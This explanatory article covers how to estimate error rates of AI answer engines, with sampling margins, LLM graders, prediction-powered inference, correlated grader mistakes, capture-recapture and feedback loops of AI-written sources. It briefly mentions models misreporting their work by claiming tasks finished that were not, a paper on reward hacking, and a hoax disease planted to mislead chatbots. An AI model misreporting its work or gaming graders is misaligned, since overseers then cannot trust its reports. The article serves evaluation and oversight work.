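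Narayanan Venkit and colleagues studied both ordinary answer engines and tools that write long research reports. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. For Perplexity's research mode, 97.5% of statements had no support in the listed sources. A figure that extreme could reflect terrible sourcing or a fault in the software that collected the pages, so readers have reason to read some of the statements before believing it. The researchers' automated judge also agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 test cases).

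All of these figures describe products from 2025 or earlier. In the BBC's own results, the share of replies with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier, smaller audit to 37% in the international one. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) said the broadcasters hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that they were still citing the 2025 results in July 2026.

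Full Fact's ten-week test in 2026 found many reliable answers, but chatbots also gave outdated figures and presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as valid everywhere. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. Most audits lack such a comparison, and The Decoder criticises Oumi's for this reason. Without one, an error rate of 9% doesn't show whether people would have done better without the overview.

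### Why 9%, 11%, 56% and 60% can all be right

These four rates have appeared in headlines and summaries as if they measured the same thing. Each has a different denominator and a different definition of failure:

| Rate | Share of what? | Questions | System | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Answers | SimpleQA | Google's overviews, February 2026 | The answer to the question is wrong |
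| 11% | Claims | Trending searches | Google's overviews, March and April 2026 | The cited pages don't mention the claim, contradict it or disagree about it |
| 56% | Correct answers | SimpleQA | Google's overviews, February 2026 | At least one claim lacks support in the linked passages |
| Over 60% | Queries | Excerpts from news articles | Eight AI search tools, February 2025 | The tool identifies the source incorrectly |

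The 9% and the 56% come from the same test. Out of 100 overviews, 9 gave a wrong answer. Of the 91 that were right, about 51 contained something the links didn't support, perhaps a detail nobody had asked about.

The 11% and 56% figures differ mostly because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of whole answers. In Xu and colleagues' data, 11% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim, which is close to Oumi's 56%.

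That match is partly luck, because the two audits differ on individual claims. Webb reports that 33% of claims lacked support, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. Oumi's rule was stricter, since a claim failed if its evidence appeared two paragraphs below the linked passage. Its questions were also harder, and its grader may have treated embellishments differently. Running both methods on the same overviews would show how much each difference contributes, but nobody has done this.

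None of the four rates measures the share of false claims among everything that Google's users read. An auditor would have to sample ordinary searches and check every claim against independent evidence to measure that. At 13 claims per overview, 1,000 overviews would require 13,000 investigations. Even judging whether sources support the claims is expensive. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues paid their annotators $25 an hour and needed about 80,000 judgements. Human annotation would have cost them roughly $167,000 at five minutes per judgement, so they used a language model instead.

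## Estimating the error rate with automated graders and a small human-checked sample

An operator that can't have people check every answer can have them check a random sample and use software to grade the rest. Say the engine answers a million questions in a month, and reviewers find 90 wrong answers in a random sample of 1,000. The operator can estimate from this sample that 9% of the month's answers were wrong, and can calculate the margin of error.

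### How far off a random sample can be

Another random 1,000 answers from the same month would probably contain a few more or fewer errors, just by chance. For an error rate *e* and a sample of *n* answers, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*)

With a measured error rate of 9% and 1,000 checked answers, the margin is about 1.8 percentage points, so the true rate for the month is probably between 7.2% and 10.8%. The amount of traffic hardly matters. A random 1,000 answers out of a billion would give the same margin. To halve the margin, the operator has to check four times as many answers.

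Comparing two versions of an engine takes many more checks. Suppose a new version lowers the error rate from 9% to 7%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. Statisticians translate those two requirements into the numbers 0.84 and 1.96:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,900 answers per version

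At about $8,300 per 1,000 checks, 5,800 checks would cost around $48,000. The operator can save money by giving both versions the same questions, because they will often fail on the same ones. Suppose that, of every 100 questions, both versions are wrong on 5, only the old version is wrong on another 4, and only the new version is wrong on another 2. Then about 1,200 questions are enough.

Finding no errors in a sample of answers doesn't prove that the rest are correct. If 1% of answers about drug interactions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. As a rule of thumb, after *n* answers without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 3/*n*. If a service gives 100,000 such answers a day, 1,000 of them could be wrong even when a sample of 300 contains no errors.

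### From flags to an error rate

An automated grader, a language model that judges whether answers are correct, can read all million answers and flag those it considers wrong. Its flag rate is not the error rate, because it misses some errors and flags some correct answers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and specificity is the share of right answers it leaves alone. Together they determine the flag rate:

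flag rate = sensitivity × *e* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *e*)

This has the same form as the complaint equation, with a grader in place of users. The difference is that an operator can measure how often a grader misses errors by comparing its verdicts with those of human reviewers. Collecting the terms that contain *e* gives:

flag rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *e* + (1 − specificity)

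Solving for *e* gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*e* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in this way for language-model graders. Take a grader that flags 8% of answers and has a specificity of 97%. If its sensitivity is 60%, the error rate is 0.05/0.57, or 8.8%. If its sensitivity is only 40%, the error rate is 0.05/0.37, or 13.5%. For every 10,000 answers, the two cases look like this:

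| | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 877 | 1,351 |
| Wrong answers that the grader flags | 526 | 541 |
| Right answers that it flags by mistake | 274 | 259 |
| Total flags | 800 | 800 |

The operator sees only the last row. Without a human-checked sample, it can't tell an engine with 877 errors from one with 1,351.

A grader that misses subtle mistakes can also make a worse engine look better. Suppose a new version makes fewer obvious mistakes but more subtle ones, so the grader's sensitivity drops from 60% to 40%. The flag rate falls from 8% to 7%, even though the error rate has risen from 8.8% to 10.8%.

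### When the correction makes things worse

The operator has to estimate sensitivity from the few wrong answers in its human-checked sample. With 90 wrong answers, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. That alone could put the corrected error rate anywhere from 7.5% to 10.6%. Adding the uncertainty about specificity widens the corrected rate's margin to about 2.4 points. Ignoring the grader and counting the errors in the same 1,000 answers would give a narrower margin of 1.8 points.

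The margin also depends on the mix of answers in the human-checked sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the human checks between right and wrong answers to reduce the margin. In this example, the ideal sample would contain about 22% wrong answers instead of 9%, which would cut the margin from 2.4 to 2.2 points.

If an operator takes the extra wrong answers from users' complaints, the estimate of how many errors the grader catches may be too high, because those are errors that a reader could recognise and a grader may find them easier too. If the grader catches 80% of them but only 60% of all errors, the corrected error rate would be 6.5% instead of 8.8%.

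The estimated error rate is less stable when the grader is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can grow sharply when the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. In the 60% example, the denominator is 0.57, and a mistake of one point in the specificity shifts the estimated error rate by 1.6 points. For a grader that catches 40% of errors and wrongly flags 30% of correct answers, the denominator is 0.1, and the same mistake shifts the estimate by about 9 points. When the denominator is zero, the grader flags correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, so its flags can't be used to estimate the error rate.

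The correction is most useful when people can't check a new sample for every version or every month. The same paper points out that an operator can reuse one set of human checks for several models, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all of them. That assumption fails in the example of the new version with subtler errors, and it may also fail when users start to ask about different subjects.

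### Prediction-powered inference

With a fresh random sample, the operator can use the grader differently and keep the human count as its main estimate. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it combines a small sample that people have labelled with a model's predictions for a much larger one. In the notation used here:

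estimate = error rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample)

Reviewers find errors in 90 of the 1,000 randomly sampled answers, or 9%, and the grader also flags 90 of the 1,000. Across the whole month, the grader flags 8%. The sample seems, by chance, to contain a larger share of dubious answers than the month as a whole, so the 9% error rate reviewers found is probably a little too high. With λ set to 0.6, the estimated error rate for the month is 9% + 0.6 × (8% − 9%) = 8.4%.

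This works even if the grader is biased. A grader that flags far too many answers does so in both the sample and the rest of the traffic, so the excess cancels out on average. The number λ controls how much the grader can move the estimate, and at λ = 0 the grader has no effect. PPI++, a refinement, picks the λ that gives the smallest margin of error, so a useless grader does little harm. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea under the name "difference estimator", according to a paper cited in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026).

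For the grader with 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity, the three ways of using 1,000 human-checked answers compare as follows, if the grader reads so much traffic that chance barely affects its flag rate:

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Count the errors in the sample and ignore the grader | ±1.8 |
| Correct the flag rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula | ±2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±1.4 |

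Without the grader, people would have to check about 1,550 answers to get a margin of ±1.4, so the grader saves roughly 550 checks. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proposes rating automatic metrics by this kind of saving. This measure gives a more modest picture of the grader's contribution than the number of answers it reads, which is a million here.

All three methods rely on the reviewers' verdicts being correct. If reviewers miss one wrong answer in five, a measured error rate of 9% means a true rate of about 11%, and a larger sample or a better formula won't reveal the difference.

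### Checking risky answers more often

Operators also want to find errors so they can fix them, and checking a simple random sample is a slow way to find them. In the example, reviewers would find about 88 errors in 1,000 answers. They would find more by concentrating on answers the grader flagged, but the sample would then no longer be representative of the traffic.

As in an audit with extra questions about drugs, the operator has to correct for this, here by weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. Out of 100,000 answers, the grader flags 8,000. The operator checks 500 of those, or 1 in 16, and 500 of the other 92,000, or 1 in 184:

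| | Flagged answers | Unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 500 | 500 |
| Errors found | 329 | 19 |
| Each error stands for | 16 answers | 184 answers |
| Estimated errors in the traffic | 5,264 | 3,496 |

The estimated total is 8,760 errors, or 8.8%.

The 19 errors in the unflagged group represent 40% of all errors in the traffic. An operator that checked only flagged answers would miss all of these, and weighting could not correct the estimate, because it works only when every answer has some chance, however small, of being selected.

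How many flagged and unflagged answers to check depends on whether the operator wants a more precise estimate or wants to find more errors. With 500 answers from each group, the margin of error is about 1.6 points and reviewers find 348 errors. With roughly 180 flagged and 820 unflagged answers, the margin would fall to 1.3 points, but reviewers would find only about 150 errors. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) covers how to allocate expensive human checks in such cases, and *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) separates the precision gained by choosing which answers to check from the precision gained in the calculation afterwards.

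### A grader that preferred the unfixed answer

How much a grader saves depends on how well its flags match real errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who planted errors in replies and tested whether a complaint helped a model fix them, found evidence that graders do worst on errors that a model can't correct without help.

They began with 500 difficult questions, mainly about programming, mathematics and logic, and replies from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four corrupted versions of each reply: one swapped a cause and its effect, one deleted a crucial detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a condition. In one example, a database command that deletes inactive users became a command that deletes all users. Human reviewers checked 64 of the 2,000 corrupted replies and confirmed that 92% of those 64 were wrong.

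The larger of the two models that revised the replies, again Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 95.6% of the errors when given a complaint that explained what to change, and 86.3% when given no complaint. A complaint that only said the reply was wrong raised the rate by about three percentage points. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of real feedback from public collections of conversations, and the larger model resolved 89% of the problems when given the feedback and 70% without it.

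Then they asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick the better of the two revisions. The grader saw the conversation and both revisions but not the complaint. In the real conversations, it preferred the larger model's revision without feedback 55% of the time and the one with feedback 33% of the time. That could be reasonable if both had fixed the problem and the first was better written. So the researchers looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not:

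| Source of the problem | Model that revised the reply | Cases | Grader chose the fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Larger | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted error | Smaller | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real conversation | Larger | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real conversation | Smaller | 274 | 54.0% |

The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. A language model judged whether each revision fixed the problem by checking it against the user's feedback. Its judgments agreed well with a human reviewer's for planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect.) For real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, based on 63 cases. Some of the replies labeled "fixed" were probably not fixed, and the grader may have been right to reject them. The 34% is therefore weak evidence of how often the grader was wrong. The 54.6%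 for planted errors is much more reliable, and it is still not far from chance.

The same experiment shows how easily a test can overstate a grader's accuracy. When the researchers paired an original reply with its corrupted copy, which differed in little except the error, the grader chose the original 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of error. The revisions also differed in wording and layout, and the grader seems to have given too much weight to polish. An operator that tested its grader only on pairs that differ in little except the error would greatly overestimate how many errors the grader catches in normal use.

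Besides style, a grader's accuracy depends on whether it knows enough to correct the answer itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash grade the smaller model's revisions, again in cases where only the revision with feedback had worked. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the error itself without a complaint, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint.

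This is a problem for anyone who collects feedback, because a complaint is most valuable when it contains information the model lacks. A grader given only the library's old page would have no reason to prefer the user's corrected time of 5 pm, and a second grader missing the same information would make the same mistake. Liu, Zhang and Choi had earlier used a model to score revisions and found that those written without feedback scored higher. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the scoring was at fault rather than the feedback.

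The grader in this experiment chose between two replies, but the Rogan–Gladen formula requires a grader that flags single answers, so none of these percentages can be used as the sensitivity in that formula. They are still a reason to measure sensitivity separately on errors that reviewers found with evidence from outside the engine, such as a phone call. The models in UXBench also erred on the generous side, mostly rating users as satisfied.

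### OpenAI's measurements on users' conversations

Web access should help a grader when it doesn't know enough to judge an answer, provided the web has the right information. OpenAI uses graders with web access on questions from its users and has published results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, gives error rates for conversations in which the models could search the web. GPT-5's thinking version got 4.5% of claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The chart also shows that GPT-5 averaged 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 averaged 7.7. This count is useful because a model could lower its error rate by saying very little.

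OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 in December 2025, again using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and a grader with web access. According to a summary on the website Aigazine, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses had a major error. The summary also gives new figures for GPT-5's thinking version, 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses.

If those figures are right, the same model had about a quarter as many wrong claims as in the earlier chart but 50% more responses with a major error. A real change in quality is unlikely to move the two rates in opposite directions. Different prompts, a different grader, or a different way of splitting responses into claims are more likely causes. The two pairs of figures differ by far more than any sampling error. Each pair can be used to compare the models tested together, but not as a stable estimate of how often ChatGPT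 is wrong.

In 2026, OpenAI changed what it reports. The hallucination chapters in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) each contain one test, based on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. The new model answers again, and OpenAI measures how often it makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones much less often. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), still has a section on this test.

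OpenAI draws random samples of traffic for other purposes. For GPT-5.6, it sampled text conversations uniformly from users who let the company use their data, replaced the last reply in each with one from the new model, and had software label the results. The labels mainly covered prohibited content and misbehaviour such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. To check the method, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with the same model. For the misbehaviour categories, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5.

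Fabricated facts were one of those categories, and OpenAI says its grader for them is known to have lower precision, meaning more of its flags are false alarms. This is hard to avoid when errors are rare. If 20 of every 100,000 replies contained a fabricated fact and the grader had a specificity of 99.9%, it would still wrongly flag about 100 replies, five times the number that contained a fabricated fact.

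Even published error rates can be hard to interpret. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch announcement. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". Astra's rate was well below Sol's each time, so their ranking did not change, but noise of that size could double or halve a rate of 4.2%.

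Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items in OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark. Readers need that number to judge how much of the change in the rate could be chance. A rate of 4.2% has a margin of about 1.8 percentage points with 500 independent items, and about 0.6 with 5,000.

### Why flagged conversations can't give the error rate

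OpenAI says the flagged conversations are unusually prone to errors, so their error rates should not be read as the rates users see in production. The rates are meant for comparing models, and OpenAI also uses them that way in announcements. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer on prompts about medicine, law and finance. Both figures are relative reductions, so they would be the same whether the older model's error rate was 10% or 0.1%.

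Flagged conversations are good for checking whether a known mistake has come back. They also contain many errors, so a few hundred of them can separate two versions that would look the same on a few hundred random answers. But the comparison is unfair to the older model if all the flagged conversations come from it. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and half of each model's errors are on questions the other gets right, the new model will fail on only half of the flagged conversations and seem twice as good, although their error rates are equal. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of "prior models". The comparison would be cleaner if neither model had written the flagged replies.

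A flagged set can also miss new errors altogether. In the football and drug example, users reported 20 of the 500 football errors and 5 of the 1,000 drug errors. Suppose a new version fixes half the football errors but doubles the drug errors by failing on questions that the old version got right. On the flagged set, it would repeat 10 of the football errors and all 5 of the drug errors, so errors would appear to fall by 40%, from 25 to 15. Across all traffic, wrong answers would have risen from 1,500 to 2,250.

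Weighting the flagged errors can't correct for this, because the operator would need to know how likely a user was to notice and report each one. That probability varies by subject and by user, and it is zero for errors that no user would recognise.

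## Finding errors that users, graders and sources share

Suppose an events listing and a tourist site copied the library's 8 pm closing time from its old page years ago. The time is wrong, but an answer engine repeats it and cites the old page, and users believe it. A reviewer who compares the answer with the page marks the claim as supported. An automated grader with web access finds the tourist site and marks the answer as correct, so the operator sees no sign of the error.

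All three checks failed because they relied, directly or through a copy, on the same old page. The result is a systematic error, which recurs across many answers because of a common cause. Collecting more complaints, citation checks or grades of the same kind won't average it out.

### Where shared errors come from

Shared errors have several causes, and they need different repairs:

| Cause | Example of a wrong or misleading answer | Why the usual checks miss it |
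|---|---|---|
| Common false belief | Elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror | Many web pages repeat it, and the grader may have learned from them |
| Outdated or copied source | The library closes at 8 pm | The cited page gives this time, and so do its copies |
| Planted content | Advice on treating an invented disease | The only pages about the disease are part of the hoax |
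| Retrieval fault | English tenancy rules for a tenant in Scotland | The cited page supports the answer, and a grader using the same search tool finds the same page |
| Omitted qualification | Two medicines are safe together, with no mention of kidney disease | A page supports every sentence in the answer |

Better search could correct the tenancy answer, because the right page exists, but not the answer about the library's hours if the new hours were posted only on the door.

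Swedish scientists invented a disease to see how AI systems would react to planted content. They gave it symptoms, a history and scientific texts, according to ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), a Slovak television report. The texts contained absurd clues, including a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. The American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) reports that the hoax still fooled chatbots and entered the scientific literature.

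Companies that write many of the pages on a subject can have a similar effect without inventing anything. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers.

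Omitted qualifications are harder to spot because every sentence in the answer may be true. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, looked for them in Google's AI Overviews. In September 2026, they searched Google using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with physician-written marking criteria for each question. A language model then graded the overviews against those criteria. The overviews received 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs.

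The physicians wrote their criteria for a chatbot's reply, so a short overview could lose points just for being short. The questions were also much longer than ordinary searches. More important for an operator, an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. A citation audit would therefore not have pointed to the inaccurate overviews. It would have had nothing to check in 17.6% of the overviews on high-risk questions and 6.4% of those on low-risk questions, because they cited no sources.

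### How often models make the same mistake

Adding a second grader helps less when both graders tend to miss the same errors. For example, two graders might each miss 200 of 1,000 wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 20% of the 200 that the first missed, and 40 errors (4%) get past both. If the second misses 70% of those 200, 140 errors (14%) get past both.

The operator could not tell these cases apart by testing each grader separately, since both graders miss 20% either way. What differs is the correlation between their mistakes, ρ. If the two graders miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, then:

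share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two models that judge the same claims. A correlation of 0 gives the 4% in the example, and one of about 0.63 gives the 14%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share errors, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

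Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also make two correct models appear to share an error. Neither explanation removes the problem for an operator, whose graders will encounter tempting mistakes too. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. A model grading weaker models overrated them because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

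Newer models still share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they shared an error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the same correlation applied to the two graders in the example, about 13% of errors would get past both.

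Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. The usual formula for *k* judges with average correlation ρ is:

effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

By this measure, the three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated that nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would have done so on fewer than one. Some of these items were ambiguous, so the human majority wasn't always clearly right. But questions with a definite answer show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority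 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model on a panel is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. An operator that relies on a panel should therefore use answers that people have checked to count the cases in which every member is wrong.

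Shared mistakes often have an identifiable cause. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions, and attributes four of those cases to a shared convention or rule of thumb. In one case, all the models gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram.

Asking one model repeatedly is no better. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law-school entrance exam and reports that when the strongest models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong answer in all five attempts. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the attempts at a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

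New evidence can help correct an answer when asking for another opinion doesn't. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. On three tests, between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on which this was tried. Giving it retrieved evidence against the answer overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. An operator could have a person check the overturned answers first, but this would miss most of the wrong ones.

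### Capture–recapture

A method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake can also estimate how many errors an operator has not found. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch shows how much of the population the first catch covered.

Say that users' reports uncover 60 errors in a month's answers and an automated grader uncovers 50, after people have confirmed them all. Thirty errors are on both lists. The grader found half of the errors that users found, so, if the two channels are independent, it probably found half of all errors. Its 50 errors then imply a total of 100:

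estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 different errors, so about 20 remain undiscovered. For small counts, statisticians often use Chapman's version, (60 + 1)(50 + 1)/(30 + 1) − 1, which gives 99. Software engineers have applied the method to inspections since 1992, treating the defects each inspector finds as one catch (*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, 2026).

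Now suppose that the month's answers contain another 100 errors that neither users nor the grader can recognise, such as old opening hours copied from site to site. Nothing on the two lists changes:

| | No invisible errors | 100 invisible errors | 1,000 invisible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by users | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Found by the grader | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Found by both | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 100 |
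| True total | 100 | 200 | 1,100 |

The estimate covers only errors that the channels had some chance of finding. Even among those, it will be too low if both channels mostly find the obvious errors, because the large overlap makes each channel look more thorough than it is. If users mostly report football errors and the grader mostly finds medical ones, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

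Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If ten of the 30 shared errors appear under different descriptions and the operator fails to recognise them as the same, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 150. In ecology, a misread genetic sample has the same effect because it creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how badly the method can fail when two lists miss the same items. Theodoro used it to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from the agents' logs, in a test system where the true number was known. An outage had damaged two of the logs at the same time. With only those two logs, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. With a different kind of record, the state of the system after the agents had finished, it contained the true number in 269 of the same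 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. In a separate simulation, where some kinds of action were more likely to go missing, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before.

An answer engine's operator should therefore choose channels that fail for different reasons. The operator would learn more from phoning libraries than from adding another grader who uses the same search tool. Both channels must also examine the same answers. If one reviews 1,000 random answers out of a million and the other collects a few hundred complaints, almost no error will appear in both, whether or not the channels are independent.

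### How errors might feed themselves

A wrong answer can lead to new sources that repeat it. Suppose a travel blogger asks an answer engine when the library closes, is told 8 pm, and publishes that time. The next time someone asks, the engine finds the blog as well as the old page. A grader that counts sources now finds two that support 8 pm, although the blogger never visited the library. Developers may later train a new model on both pages.

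Researchers have measured parts of this loop in deployed products. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. The detector classified about 16% of the 19,154 readable pages as AI-written. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. The true share may be higher, because the detector missed 31% of 105 sampled articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

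In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than pages by people on searches about subjects such as health and money, even after the researchers accounted for search rank. The difference came mainly from cited pages that were not among the retrieved search results. This doesn't show that Google prefers AI-written text as such, because the overviews may cite these pages for another reason, such as answering questions more directly.

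In *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, Lambert uses the same collection of search queries and reports that 7.7% of cited pages in Google's top 100 results were AI-written, compared with 12.8% of cited pages outside the top 100. Originality.ai, which published the article, sells AI detectors and has an interest in the result. Pages from outside the top results also aren't necessarily worse. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results, but that the cited sites as a group were more credible than the others on that page.

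All these audits measure who or what wrote a page. None of them measures whether it is false, and a careful company may use AI to write accurate pages. The evidence for the rest of the loop is weaker:

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Engines cite AI-written pages | Measured, with imperfect detectors |
| People click through to websites less | Measured in browsing data and field experiments |
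| False content spreads from the web into chatbots' answers | Shown in individual cases, such as the invented disease |
| Engines cite copies of their own wrong answers | Plausible, but the citation audits don't trace where errors began |
| Reference sites receive fewer corrections | Inferred from the fall in clicks |
| New models learn the errors and repeat them | Feared; Lambert warns of it but gives no measurement |

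The fall in visits could matter because some readers correct what they read. Fortune (2025) reports, using Pew's data, that people who saw an AI summary were also more likely to end their browsing session. Someone who never opens the library's old page can't tell the library that the page is out of date. But most visitors to a reference site never correct anything, so losing casual readers may do less harm than losing a few regular editors.

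In a simple model, the seriousness of the loop depends on *R*, the average number of new wrong pages that each wrong page leads to before someone corrects it. If *R* is below 1, the copying eventually stops, and 100 original wrong pages become 100/(1 − *R*) in total, which is 200 if *R* is 0.5 and 1,000 if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the number of wrong pages keeps growing until something else stops it. Answer engines could raise *R* by making copying easier and corrections rarer, or lower it by finding the corrected page and ignoring the copies. The audits of AI-written sources can't show which effect is larger.

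### Evidence from outside the loop

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that graders' scores and disagreements cannot reveal an error all the graders share, unless the operator has an outside reference or makes further assumptions.

Contradictions provide a small amount of outside evidence. An operator can have two graders judge each of two claims separately: "The library is open at 7 pm on Sundays" and "The library is closed at 7 pm on Sundays". If both graders accept both claims, they share an error, and the operator can tell without calling the library. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models. Such contradictions accounted for between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts. The method can't detect the error when both graders have read the old page, because they will consistently accept "open" and reject "closed".

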